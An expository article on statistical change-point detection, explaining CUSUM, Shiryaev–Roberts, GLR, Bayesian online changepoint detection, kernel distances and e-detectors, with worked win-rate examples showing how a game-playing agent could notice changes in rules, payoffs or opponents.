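# Change-point detection for noticing that an environment or a game has changed

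## What a change-point is and how a game can change

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with finding when the process behind a series of measurements changed. Its applications include power networks, internet traffic, epidemics and seismology, according to the survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. The same mathematics applies to a player who has learned which moves work in a game. That knowledge is reliable only until the game changes, and often nobody announces the change, so the player has to infer it from what they observe.

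In the standard set-up, observations $X_1, X_2, \dots$ arrive one at a time. Up to some time $T$, each observation comes independently from one probability distribution, the pre-change distribution. After $T$, each comes from another, the post-change distribution. The time of the switch is the change-point. The observer does not know $T$, and there may be no change at all, written $T = \infty$. Papers differ on which observation marks the change-point. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) uses the last pre-change observation, while *gridcp* (2026), a paper on a Python package for change detection, uses the first post-change one. The choice shifts every reported delay by one observation and otherwise matters little. A single outlier, after which the stream returns to its old behaviour, does not normally count as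 a change-point.

### Finished records and live streams

Offline and online change-point detection are different tasks. Offline detection starts after all the data have been collected and divides them into stretches that each look uniform. This is sometimes called signal segmentation (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018, *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*). *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) divides the offline task into testing whether there was any change, locating it, and putting a margin of error on the location. Online detection happens while the data arrive. After each new observation, a rule called the detector either raises an alarm or waits for more data, using only the observations so far.

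Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, give an example from basketball. They took the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margin in every regular-season game from 2010–11 to 2017–18 and set up a detector for a rise in the team's average margin from −1 or worse to better than +1. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. An analyst with data from all eight seasons could use the later games to help place the change, but the detector used only the games up to that night. An agent in the middle of a game also has only past observations, so it has to solve this online version of the problem to notice a change in time to respond.

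Changes also differ in how they unfold. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives every change a start and an end and defines its width as the distance between them. An abrupt change has width zero. In a gradual change, the old and new distributions coexist, with more and more observations coming from the new one. In an incremental change, a single distribution shifts continuously. Old conditions can also return. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, list this case separately because a player who has discarded the old knowledge has to learn it again. Classical theory is mostly about abrupt changes. A world that stays constant between a finite number of them is called piecewise stationary.

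### How to score a detector

Xie and colleagues illustrate the basic difficulty with simulated data. Their observations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 until observation 500, when the mean moves to 0.1, a shift too small to see in a plot. They ran CUSUM, a classical detector that keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. With the alarm threshold at 2, it fired 60 observations after the shift, which is its detection delay. That delay would be two months with one observation a day, or one second with sixty a second. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have caught the shift sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112, long before the shift. Every detector faces this trade-off between delay and false alarms, so a detection delay is hard to judge without a false-alarm figure.

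There are two common ways to state the false-alarm figure. The average run length, or ARL, is the expected time until an alarm when nothing ever changes:

$$\mathrm{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau],$$

where $\tau$ is the time of the alarm and the subscript $\infty$ stands for a stream without a change-point. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. In the basketball example Shin and colleagues guaranteed an ARL of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The other figure is the probability of false alarm, or PFA, the chance that the detector ever fires on a stream in which nothing changes:

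$$\mathrm{PFA} = \mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau < \infty).$$

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain why no detector can have both a PFA below 1 and a finite ARL, such as a PFA of 5% and an ARL of 1,000. If the PFA is 5%, the alarm never comes on 95% of unchanged streams. On those streams $\tau$ is infinite, and an average that includes infinite values with positive probability is itself infinite. The same argument applies to any PFA below 1. It follows that a detector with a finite ARL has a PFA of 1, meaning that it eventually raises an alarm on practically every unchanged stream. The designer therefore has to choose which measure to limit. A PFA limit suits a setting where even one false alarm would be disastrous, while an ARL limit suits one where the agent can tolerate an occasional false alarm and start monitoring again.

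A detector with a good ARL can still raise early false alarms too often. For example, a detector that fires on the first observation half the time and on observation 1,999 the other half has an ARL of 1,000. Some recent detectors therefore also come with a guaranteed limit on the chance of an early false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) proves that, for its detectors, the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ observations is at most $m/A$, where $A$ is the guaranteed ARL. With $A = 1{,}000$, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten observations is at most 1%.

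A PFA limit can make the average detection delay infinite. Saha and Ramdas consider an observer who knows neither distribution in advance, so the post-change distribution could have been in force from the start. If it was, there was no change to detect, and a detector with a PFA of 5% must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. If the stream instead begins with a few observations from the old distribution, and the new distribution could also have produced those values, the detector still has some chance of never raising an alarm, so its average delay is infinite. Results for these detectors therefore give an upper bound on the delay that holds with high probability.

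Even under an ARL limit, no single detector is best, because the delay depends on when the change comes and on the observations before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that no procedure minimises the expected delay for every possible change-point. Lorden proposed judging a detector by its worst-case expected delay over all change-points and all earlier observations. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder criterion, which takes the worst change-point but averages over the earlier observations.

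Below, PFA (probability of false alarm) means the chance that the alarm ever fires when nothing changes. In Bayesian work, where the analyst starts with a probability distribution over when the change will come, PFA means the chance that the alarm fires before the change. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) points out that this Bayesian quantity is not well defined when the change-point is unknown and has no such distribution, so work on that case uses the mean time to a false alarm instead.

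### A game as one player sees it

A player in a game acts as well as observes, and the multi-armed bandit is the simplest model of this. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a room full of gambling machines. In each round the agent pulls the arm of one machine and receives a random payoff, but does not see what the other machines would have paid. A policy is the agent's rule for picking its next action from what it has seen. Regret is how much worse the policy does than the best possible choice.

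In a changing world "the best possible choice" needs some care. Suppose that machine A pays 1 per round for 500 rounds and then nothing, while machine B does the reverse. An agent that pulls A throughout collects 500, and so would any other agent that stuck to one machine, so by comparison with the best single machine it has lost nothing. An agent that switched at the right moment would have collected 1,000. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, use the second comparison, known as dynamic regret:

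$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(\max_a \mu_{a,t} - \mu_{a_t,t}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mu_{a,t}$ is the mean payoff of machine $a$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the machine the agent pulled. From here on, regret means this version. Slow detection increases regret because each round spent on the wrong machine after a change adds to the sum.

In most games, unlike in a bandit, an action can affect which options are available later, so the usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, and a reward function that gives the payoff. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes a changing MDP with one transition function that applies until the first change-point, another that applies until the second, and so on,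 and a similar sequence of reward functions.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain their subject with the example of a predator chasing prey. A version played on a grid of squares shows the ways a game can change. The state is the two animals' positions, the predator's actions are its steps, and it earns a point for catching the prey.

A rule change gives the same move a different effect, which changes the transition function in the model. For example, the ground turns to ice and a step north now carries the predator two squares instead of one. A payoff change alters only the reward function. Everything moves as before, but a catch in the left half of the grid no longer earns anything. In an opponent change, the ground and the points stay the same, but another player behaves differently. For example, the prey used to run for the nearest corner and now starts to circle. "Opponent" here includes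 partners.

It is less obvious where an opponent change belongs in the model, because an MDP has only one player in it. From the predator's side the prey is part of the environment. If the prey picks step $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(b \mid s)$, the transition function that the predator experiences is

$$P_{\text{eff}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

A new prey policy $\pi$ changes the left-hand side even though the rules, $P$, stay the same. When payoffs depend on both players' moves, the reward function the predator experiences changes in the same way. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues treat this as the central problem of learning among other learners, because each player's environment keeps changing as the others adapt.

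The division into rules, payoffs and opponents is coarse. Run and Ding, who survey agents that adapt only through the record of past interaction they are given, also count changes in what the agent can observe, in its instructions or tools, and in the quality of the examples it learned from. They also separate announced changes from changes the agent must infer. An agent that reacts correctly to the message "the scoring has changed" shows that it can follow an instruction, which is a different ability from detection.

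### What an agent can watch

An agent in a game could attach a detector to several streams of data. Payoffs are the most obvious. It can also watch the states that follow its actions. On the ice, the predator's first double step north reveals the change, possibly long before any catch is won or lost. An agent with a model of the game can watch its own prediction errors, which reduce a complicated state to one number per step, though the errors also change while the model is still improving. If the agent can see the other players' moves, it can watch those directly.

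Different changes can produce the same fall in the average score, which is the stream most people would look at first. Take rock-paper-scissors with a point for a win and a point off for a loss, against an opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Always playing rock earns an average of 0.4 points a round. If the opponent switches to playing all three equally often, rock earns 0. It also earns 0 if the opponent keeps playing the same way but a win is worth only a third of a point. The average is the same in both cases, but the frequencies of the opponent's moves change only in the first.

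The score can also stay level or rise when something important has changed. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, give the example of a robot with a weakened joint that its current task hardly uses. In the extreme case the change is dormant, meaning it leaves no trace in the data the current policy collects. A single average over a long run can also hide a change that hurt performance. Run and Ding point out that an agent that recovers at once after each shift can have the same average as one that collapses after each shift and plays very well in between.

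Noise can also make a change hard to detect. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two cooperating agents, a speaker that knows which coloured landmark is the goal and a listener that has to move there. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the researchers changed either the colours of the landmarks or the landmark that earned the reward. The new reward rule visibly bent the learning curve, but the new colours barely affected it. A standard statistical test on the raw score per episode raised an alarm in only one of three runs for each kind of change. Those two alarms came 18,424 and 4,178 episodes after the change, so late that they may have been unrelated to it.

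Smoothing the scores first seemed to fix this, with average delays of 104 episodes for the reward change and 52 for the colour change. But the smoothed detector had raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or roughly one every 67. A detector that fired at random at that rate would have raised its next alarm about as quickly. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's proposed method, which tests how sharply the smoothed score is changing, took longer, around 250 to 260 episodes, but raised only about ten alarms before the change. With a false alarm every 2,000 episodes or so, a delay of 260 is hard to attribute to luck, even with only three runs of each kind.

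## Theory: detecting a change when the possible distributions are known

Suppose a move won 60% of its rounds while an agent was learning a game, but its win rate may later drop to 40%. The rounds are independent and there are no draws. The agent knows both percentages, but not when or whether the drop will come. Statisticians have proved more about this version of the problem than about any other, and an agent that knows less can expect to do worse.

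### Turning wins and losses into evidence

A loss has probability 0.6 after the change and 0.4 before it, so it is 1.5 times as probable under the post-change distribution. That factor is the likelihood ratio of a loss. The likelihood ratio of a win is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Ratios from independent rounds multiply, so it is easier to use their logarithms, which add up:

$$\ell(X) = \log\frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}.$$

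Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probabilities before and after the change. With natural logarithms, each loss adds 0.405 to the evidence for a change and each win subtracts 0.405.

While the move still wins 60% of the time, the average step is 0.4 × 0.405 − 0.6 × 0.405, or −0.081. After the drop it is +0.081. The post-change average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x)\,\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

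It measures how fast evidence builds up once the change has happened, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

A plain running total of these steps makes a poor detector. After 1,000 rounds at 60% the total stands near −81, and after the drop it needs another 1,000 rounds just to climb back to zero. E. S. Page's CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), published in 1954, avoids this by measuring how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far. That is the same as resetting the sum whenever it would go below zero:

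$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

CUSUM raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Xie and colleagues point out that $W_n$ is also the evidence for a change at whichever past moment makes that evidence strongest, so CUSUM in effect estimates the change-point as it goes along. In the example, a player could keep the count on their fingers, adding one for a loss and subtracting one for a win, but never going below zero.

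The Shiryaev–Roberts detector adds up the evidence for every possible change-point instead of taking the largest. It uses the likelihood ratios themselves, $\Lambda_n = e^{\ell(X_n)}$, and it also needs only one number in memory:

$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,\Lambda_n, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

The 1 adds the possibility that the change came just before this round. If nothing has changed, the average likelihood ratio of a round is exactly 1 (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.67), so $R_n$ grows by 1 per round on average. The average value of $R$ at a false alarm therefore equals the average time to that alarm, so a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000.

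In this invented run the move drops to 40% after round 4.

| Round | Result | CUSUM $W_n$ | Shiryaev–Roberts $R_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | loss | 0.41 | 2.50 |
| 3 | win | 0 | 2.33 |
| 4 | win | 0 | 2.22 |
| 5 | loss | 0.41 | 4.83 |
| 6 | loss | 0.81 | 8.75 |
| 7 | win | 0.41 | 6.50 |
| 8 | loss | 0.81 | 11.25 |
| 9 | loss | 1.22 | 18.4 |
| 10 | loss | 1.62 | 29.1 |
| 11 | win | 1.22 | 20.0 |
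| 12 | loss | 1.62 | 31.6 |

Six of the eight rounds since the change were losses, and both detectors are still far from an alarm. For an average run length (ARL) of 10,000, CUSUM's standard threshold is log 10,000, or 9.21. Reaching it takes a net count of 23 losses.

Both methods improve on the older Shewhart chart from industrial quality control, which tests each observation separately. Xie and colleagues report that the Shewhart chart has the best chance of catching a change on the observation where it happens. But if the only observations are wins and losses, its best options are to raise an alarm at every loss or never raise one.

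### Which detector is best, and in what sense

The claim that a detector is optimal depends on how one measures its delay. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, used the stricter of the two worst-case measures introduced earlier. With $\nu$ as the last pre-change observation, it is

$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[(\tau-\nu)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_\nu\right].$$

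The "ess sup" is the largest expected delay over all histories before the change, ignoring histories of probability zero. For CUSUM, the expected delay is largest after any history that leaves the sum at zero, such as a winning streak just before the drop. Lorden showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this measure: as the required ARL grows, the ratio of its delay to the smallest possible delay tends to 1. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal. For any required ARL, no detector has a smaller worst-case delay than a CUSUM whose threshold gives exactly that ARL.

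Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, used the milder measure, which counts only runs with no alarm before the change:

$$\sup_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[\tau-\nu \mid \tau > \nu\right].$$

Pollak's rule is a Shiryaev–Roberts detector that starts from a suitably chosen random value instead of zero. The difference between its delay and the best possible delay shrinks to zero as the ARL grows. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), the same is true with a carefully chosen fixed starting value. *Quickest Change Detection* notes that CUSUM is also asymptotically optimal by Pollak's measure.

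In a game, the choice between Pollak's and Lorden's measures depends on what causes the change. In *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), Moustakides derived Pollak's measure by assuming that the time of the change does not depend on the observations, and Lorden's by assuming that it may. Pollak's measure therefore fits a scoring rule that changes on a fixed date. Lorden's fits an opponent who watches the same rounds and chooses when to switch, because such an opponent could wait until a winning streak has brought the CUSUM counter down to zero.

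Pollak's problem had no general solution at a fixed ARL for forty years, until Tajer (2026) gave one in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*. The method represents a detector by the probability that it has not yet raised an alarm after each possible history. Finding the largest achievable ARL for a given limit on the delay then becomes a linear optimisation problem, and a search over delay limits finds the smallest one at which the required ARL is achievable. The resulting rules resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, except that the 1 in the recursion and the alarm threshold can both vary over time.

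Tajer also proved that the usual Shiryaev–Roberts rules are not always optimal. In one example, a signal appears with probability 1/4 before the change and 1/2 after it, and the required ARL is only 2. The best possible worst-case delay is 1.5 observations, but no Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold gets below 2, whatever its starting value. The gap looks much smaller in more ordinary cases. For a shift in the mean of a bell curve at an ARL of 10, Tajer's computed rules beat the best Shiryaev–Roberts rule by at most about 2%. An agent that knows both distributions therefore loses little by using the simpler Shiryaev–Roberts rule.

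### Why the delay is log(ARL) divided by the KL divergence

For a large ARL $\gamma$, the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D}.$$

*Beyond boundaries* sets out Lorden's argument that CUSUM achieves the lower bound on detection delay. The argument starts with a simpler test that adds up the evidence from one fixed round onwards, with no resetting. If nothing has changed, the chance that this test's likelihood ratio ever reaches 10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new copy of the test at every round and raising an alarm as soon as any copy reaches 10,000. Lorden proved that the ARL of this procedure, the average number of rounds before a false alarm, is at least 10,000. After a change, the copy that starts at the right moment gains 0.081 per round on average in its log-likelihood ratio. It needs to reach 9.21, the natural log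 of 10,000, which takes about 9.21/0.081, or 114 rounds, and this matches the lower bound.

No detector can do much better. Suppose a detector nearly always raises an alarm within $m$ rounds of a change. The results that set it off typically have a likelihood ratio of about $e^{mD}$, because the log evidence grows by $D$ per round. An unchanged game can produce the same results by luck, with a probability smaller by roughly that factor, and they would set off a false alarm. Each stretch of $m$ unchanged rounds therefore has at least about an $e^{-mD}$ chance of a false alarm, which limits the ARL to roughly $m\,e^{mD}$. For the ARL to reach $\gamma$, $m$ has to be at least about $\log\gamma/D$, apart from terms that matter less as $\gamma$ grows.

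The delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so making false alarms 10,000 times rarer, by raising the ARL from 10,000 to 100 million, only doubles the delay, from 114 rounds to 227. Small changes take much longer to detect, because the KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change. If the move falls from 60% to 55% instead of 40%, the drop is a quarter of the size, the KL divergence is about 0.0051, and the formula gives a delay of about 1,800 rounds.

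These figures are approximations, and at moderate ARLs they are too high. The finger-counting version of CUSUM can be calculated exactly. With an alarm at a count of 23, the average delay from a count of zero is 105 rounds, but the ARL is about 168,000, far above the target of 10,000. An alarm at 17 cuts the delay to 75 rounds and still gives an ARL of 14,700. The formula overshoots more for weak changes, where the factor $m$ in front of $e^{mD}$ has a larger effect. For the fall to 55% at an ARL of 10,000, the formula gives a delay of 1,800 rounds, while a standard approximation that treats the sum as a continuous random motion gives about 590. Even with these lower figures, the small change takes about eight times as long to detect as the large one.

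### When the agent has the numbers wrong

All of this assumes that the agent knows the correct distributions before and after the change. The counter that raises an alarm at 23 was built for a fall to 40%. If the move's win rate falls to 55% instead, losses are still less common than wins, so the count keeps drifting back to zero. It reaches 23 only through an unusual run of losses, which takes about 5,300 rounds on average. A CUSUM detects a change quickly only if its average step is positive under the new distribution.

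An error in the agent's estimate of the old win rate causes false alarms. If the move has always won 55% of the time but the agent believes the rate is 60%, the counter raises a false alarm about every 5,300 rounds. If the true rate is 50%, it raises one about every 550 rounds. Errors of this size are easy to make, because a win rate measured over 100 rounds has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

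Dependence between rounds can also make false alarms more frequent. Suppose that rounds come in pairs and the second always repeats the result of the first, while the overall win rate stays at 60%. CUSUM then counts each piece of evidence twice, and the average time to a false alarm falls from 168,000 rounds to about 3,700. For cases where the dependence is known, Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that uses the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones. In an MDP, that would be the probability of the next state given the current state and action. The delay formula still holds under some technical conditions, with the long-run average evidence per step in place of the KL divergence.

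### Estimating the new distribution

Often the agent knows its old win rate well but has no idea what the new one will be. The generalized likelihood ratio, or GLR, fills the gap with an estimate. For every possible change-point $k$, it takes the win rate $\hat p$ observed since then and asks how much better that rate explains the recent rounds than the old one does:

$$G_n = \max_{k<n}\ (n-k)\left[\hat p\log\frac{\hat p}{0.6} + (1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{0.4}\right].$$

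The bracket is the KL divergence between the recent win rate and the old one. If the last 100 rounds contain 40 wins, they contribute 100 × 0.081 = 8.1. With 45 wins, they contribute 4.6. The formula as written also increases when the win rate improves.

This flexibility makes false alarms more likely at a given threshold. The GLR uses whichever new win rate best fits the data, so chance streaks score higher and the threshold has to rise. Lorden's bound on this effect depends on the smallest change that the agent wants to catch. For changes of 5 percentage points or more in either direction and an ARL of 10,000, it raises the threshold from 9.2 to about 17.3, which would put the delay for the fall to 40% near 210 rounds. *Beyond boundaries* calls the bound "usually overly pessimistic", so a threshold set by simulation should give a shorter delay. For very large ARLs, the extra delay becomes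 a negligible fraction of the total, so the method is asymptotically optimal for every new win rate that it covers.

The extra computation is harder to avoid. CUSUM updates one number per round, but the GLR has to check every possible change-point, so round 10,000 takes about 10,000 comparisons. The usual fix is to consider only recent change-points, but a detector with too short a window rarely detects small changes. Over 700 rounds, a fall to 55% builds up only about 3.6 units of evidence on average, well below either threshold.

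*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) lists two alternatives. A mixture detector averages the likelihood ratio over possible new win rates instead of taking the best fit, and it usually has the same computing problem. A robust detector is an ordinary CUSUM built for the hardest to detect of the changes that matter, so it still tracks only one number. In the example, the agent would build it for a fall to 55%. At the standard threshold, it would then detect a fall to 40% after about 260 rounds, compared with 114 for a detector built for that fall. This is still much faster than the 5,300 rounds needed when a detector is built for a larger fall than the one that occurs.

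None of these methods deals with uncertainty about the old distribution. Mei (2006) addressed that case in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* by reversing the usual optimization problem. Mei fixed the acceptable delay for a given post-change distribution and looked for the detector with the fewest false alarms.

### Keeping track of the time since the last change

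A Bayesian agent also assumes something about how often changes come. In Albert Shiryaev's classical version, the change has the same small probability $\rho$ of arriving at each round. The agent updates the probability that the change has already arrived and raises an alarm once this is high enough. If the assumptions hold, no rule with the same chance of an alarm before the change has a shorter average delay. As $\rho$ goes to zero, the method becomes Shiryaev–Roberts. The method still requires knowing both distributions and allows for only one change.

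*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) removed both restrictions. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length, meaning the time since the last change. For each run length, it estimates current conditions using only the observations since that change. For wins and losses, this takes two counts per run length. The prior assumption is the hazard rate $H$, the probability that the current run ends at a given step. If runs last 250 rounds on average and always have the same chance of ending, $H$ is 1/250.

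When a new result $x_t$ arrives, the method works out how probable each run length $r$ made it. Call this $\pi_t^{(r)}$. Then each run either grows by one or ends:

$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1}=r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,(1-H),$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,H.$$

The method divides these numbers by their total to turn them into probabilities. It then adds the new result to the counts for each surviving run and starts an empty set of counts for a run that has just begun.

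Suppose an agent has won 60 of 100 rounds and then loses five in a row. If nothing has changed, the probability of five losses is about 0.012. If the win rate changed just before the losses, and every new rate was equally likely, the probability is 1/6, about 14 times as high. But with a hazard of 1/250, a change at exactly that point was unlikely beforehand, so the odds in favour of it are still only about 1 to 18.

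An agent needs a further rule to turn this output into an alarm. When the hazard is constant, the rule can't use the probability that the run length is exactly zero, because that probability equals $H$ after every observation, whatever the data. Dividing the second formula by the sum of both shows this. The evidence for a change appears a few rounds later, as probability builds up on short run lengths, so the agent could raise an alarm when most of the probability lies on runs that began recently. Adams and MacKay give no ARL or PFA guarantee for any such rule. They demonstrated the method on measurements from drilling a well, daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped at the visible jumps in the mean, but they reported neither delays nor false-alarm rates.

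The list of run lengths grows by one at every step, so the memory and computation needed per step grow too. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) describes this growth in both Adams and MacKay's method and an equivalent one that Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu found independently. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the tail of the distribution once its total probability falls below a limit such as 1 in 10,000. The average memory and computation per step then depend on the typical run length rather than how long the stream has been running.

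A badly chosen hazard rate shifts the balance between delay and false alarms. Evidence for a change has to outweigh the assumed rarity of changes, so a hazard ten times too small requires an extra log 10, or 2.3, units of evidence. In the 60-to-40 example, that adds roughly 28 rounds of delay. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) also warns that very small hazard rates make it hard to predict the next values accurately enough. A hazard that is too large keeps too much probability on short runs, so the agent estimates its win rate from fewer rounds than it should.

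The model's other assumptions can also be wrong. It assumes that observations within a run are independent, so streaks in an unchanged game can look like new runs. It also assumes that conditions before and after a change are unrelated, so it has to relearn old rules when they return.

### A guarantee for a whole game

A false alarm can occur during a single game even when the ARL is long. The counter set at 23, whose ARL is 168,000, has about a 6% chance of a false alarm within 10,000 rounds. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, therefore limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole game of $T$ rounds. They measure speed by latency, the smallest number of rounds $d$ such that, for every change-point that leaves $d$ rounds to play, the delay reaches $d$ with at most some small probability. Learning algorithms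 that restart after each alarm need to limit both the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a long delay.

Huang and Veeravalli proved that the latency of any detector must grow at least in proportion to $\log T$. They also showed that CUSUM can match this rate if its threshold rises over time. At round $n$ the threshold is

$$\log\left(\zeta(r)\,\frac{n^r}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted false-alarm probability, $r$ is any number above 1, and $\zeta(r) = 1 + 2^{-r} + 3^{-r} + \dots$ is a constant. The chance of a false alarm at later and later times then shrinks fast enough for the total to stay below $\delta$, even if the game never ends. The agent does not need to know $T$.

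For the fall from 60% to 40%, with $\delta$ = 1% and $r$ = 1.1, the finger count that triggers an alarm rises from about 30 at round 100 to 43 at round 10,000. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees that, with 99% probability, the alarm comes within about 570 rounds of the change. Ignoring vanishing terms, the lower bound for any detector is about 90 rounds. In Huang and Veeravalli's simulations, where the mean of a bell curve moves from 0 to 1, latency rose linearly with $\log T$, as the theory predicts. The lower bound also seemed too optimistic in these simulations.

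Their GLR version can be used without knowing either distribution. It requires only a limit on how widely the observations can vary, which wins and losses always satisfy, and a stretch of rounds before any change in which to learn what is normal. Its guarantee is much weaker, however. For a 20-point fall in the win rate with both error probabilities at 1%, the recommended learning stretch in a game of 10,000 rounds is about 7,400 rounds, and the bound on the latency is about another 7,400. Together they exceed the length of the game, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. In a game of 100,000 rounds, both figures are about 8,400. The simulated GLR detector was much faster than its bound, and Huang and Veeravalli think a tighter bound may be possible.

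## Theory: detecting any change in distribution without a model

Suppose a move has always paid exactly 0.5 points, then begins to pay 0 or 1 with equal chance. The average is still 0.5, so a detector that tracks only the average will miss the change. The change matters to a player who needs half a point to win the match, because the move used to guarantee the win and now gives it only half the time.

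An agent that knew the old distribution would notice the change at the first 0 or 1, because neither value could occur before. If it has only seen a long run of 0.5s, it can't be so sure, because a rare 0 or 1 may always have been possible. CUSUM and its relatives use a likelihood ratio, so they need at least a family of distributions. The detectors below don't need such a family, but each makes some other assumption instead.

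### Comparing recent data with older data

One approach is to measure how far apart the old and new distributions are as a whole. A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two observations are. For example, $k(x,y) = e^{-2(x-y)^2}$ equals 1 for identical payoffs and shrinks as they move apart. If $X$ and $X'$ are two older observations and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two recent ones, the squared kernel distance is

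$$\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

In the example, two old payoffs are always identical, so the first term is 1. Two new payoffs match half the time and otherwise have a similarity of 0.135, so their average similarity is 0.568. An old and a new payoff are always 0.5 apart, with a similarity of 0.607. The squared distance is 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35, so the change is visible. With the simpler kernel $k(x,y) = xy$, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages, which is zero here. A kernel is called characteristic if it gives a positive distance for every pair of different distributions, as the bell-shaped one above does.

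Running this online takes a lot of computation because the standard estimates compare observations pair by pair, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain in their review of the field. At round 10,000, comparing the newest observation with all the earlier ones takes about 10,000 kernel evaluations. The agent also has to decide which observations count as recent. Researchers have reduced the computation by splitting the data into blocks, by using sliding windows of one or several lengths, and by replacing each observation with a short list of random features whose averages are easy to update. Most of these shortcuts add settings that affect performance, such as a window length or a smoothing rate. A 2025 method by Florian Kalinke and Shakeel Gavioli-Akilagun uses random features without a window.

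Setting the alarm threshold is another problem, because two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, and how much they differ depends on the distribution. If payoffs normally vary a lot, a kernel distance of 0.05 may be due to chance, but if they have never varied, the same distance is strong evidence of a change. Betting-based methods avoid this problem because their thresholds don't depend on the old distribution.

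### Bets that start at every round

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payout on a stake of 1. The bettor can't expect to profit if nothing has changed, so a large payout is evidence of a change. Likelihood ratios are e-values, but an agent can also construct e-values without specifying any distribution.

In the opening example, let $Y$ be the distance between the payoff and 0.5. Suppose the agent assumes only that $Y$ averages at most 0.1 while nothing has changed. Then

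$$E = 1 + 5\,(Y - 0.1)$$

is an e-value. A payoff of 0.5 halves the stake, while a payoff of 0 or 1 triples it.

The change may come at any time, so Shin and colleagues start a new bet with a stake of 1 at every round and let all the earlier bets continue. If $E_n$ is the payout factor in round $n$, the total value of the bets is

$$M_n = (1 + M_{n-1})\,E_n, \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with an e-value in place of the likelihood ratio. While the move's payoff is 0.5, $M_n$ settles near 1. After the change, it rises to 6, 21, 66, 201, 606, 1,821, 5,466 and 16,401. With a threshold of 10,000, the alarm sounds at the eighth payoff after the change.

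The ARL guarantee follows much as it does for Shiryaev–Roberts. Each round adds a stake of 1, and if nothing has changed, none of the bets has an expected profit. So under any rule for when to stop, the expected value of the bets is at most the expected number of rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau].$$

Shin and colleagues call any process with this property an e-detector. At an alarm, $M_\tau$ is at least the threshold $A$, so the ARL is also at least $A$. The same property limits the chance of a false alarm within $m$ rounds to $m/A$. If the bettor stops at the alarm or at round $m$, whichever comes first, the total staked is at most $m$, so $A$ times the chance of an alarm by then is also at most $m$. Tracking only the most valuable bet instead of the sum gives a version of CUSUM. It never raises an alarm before the sum does, so its ARL is at least as long.

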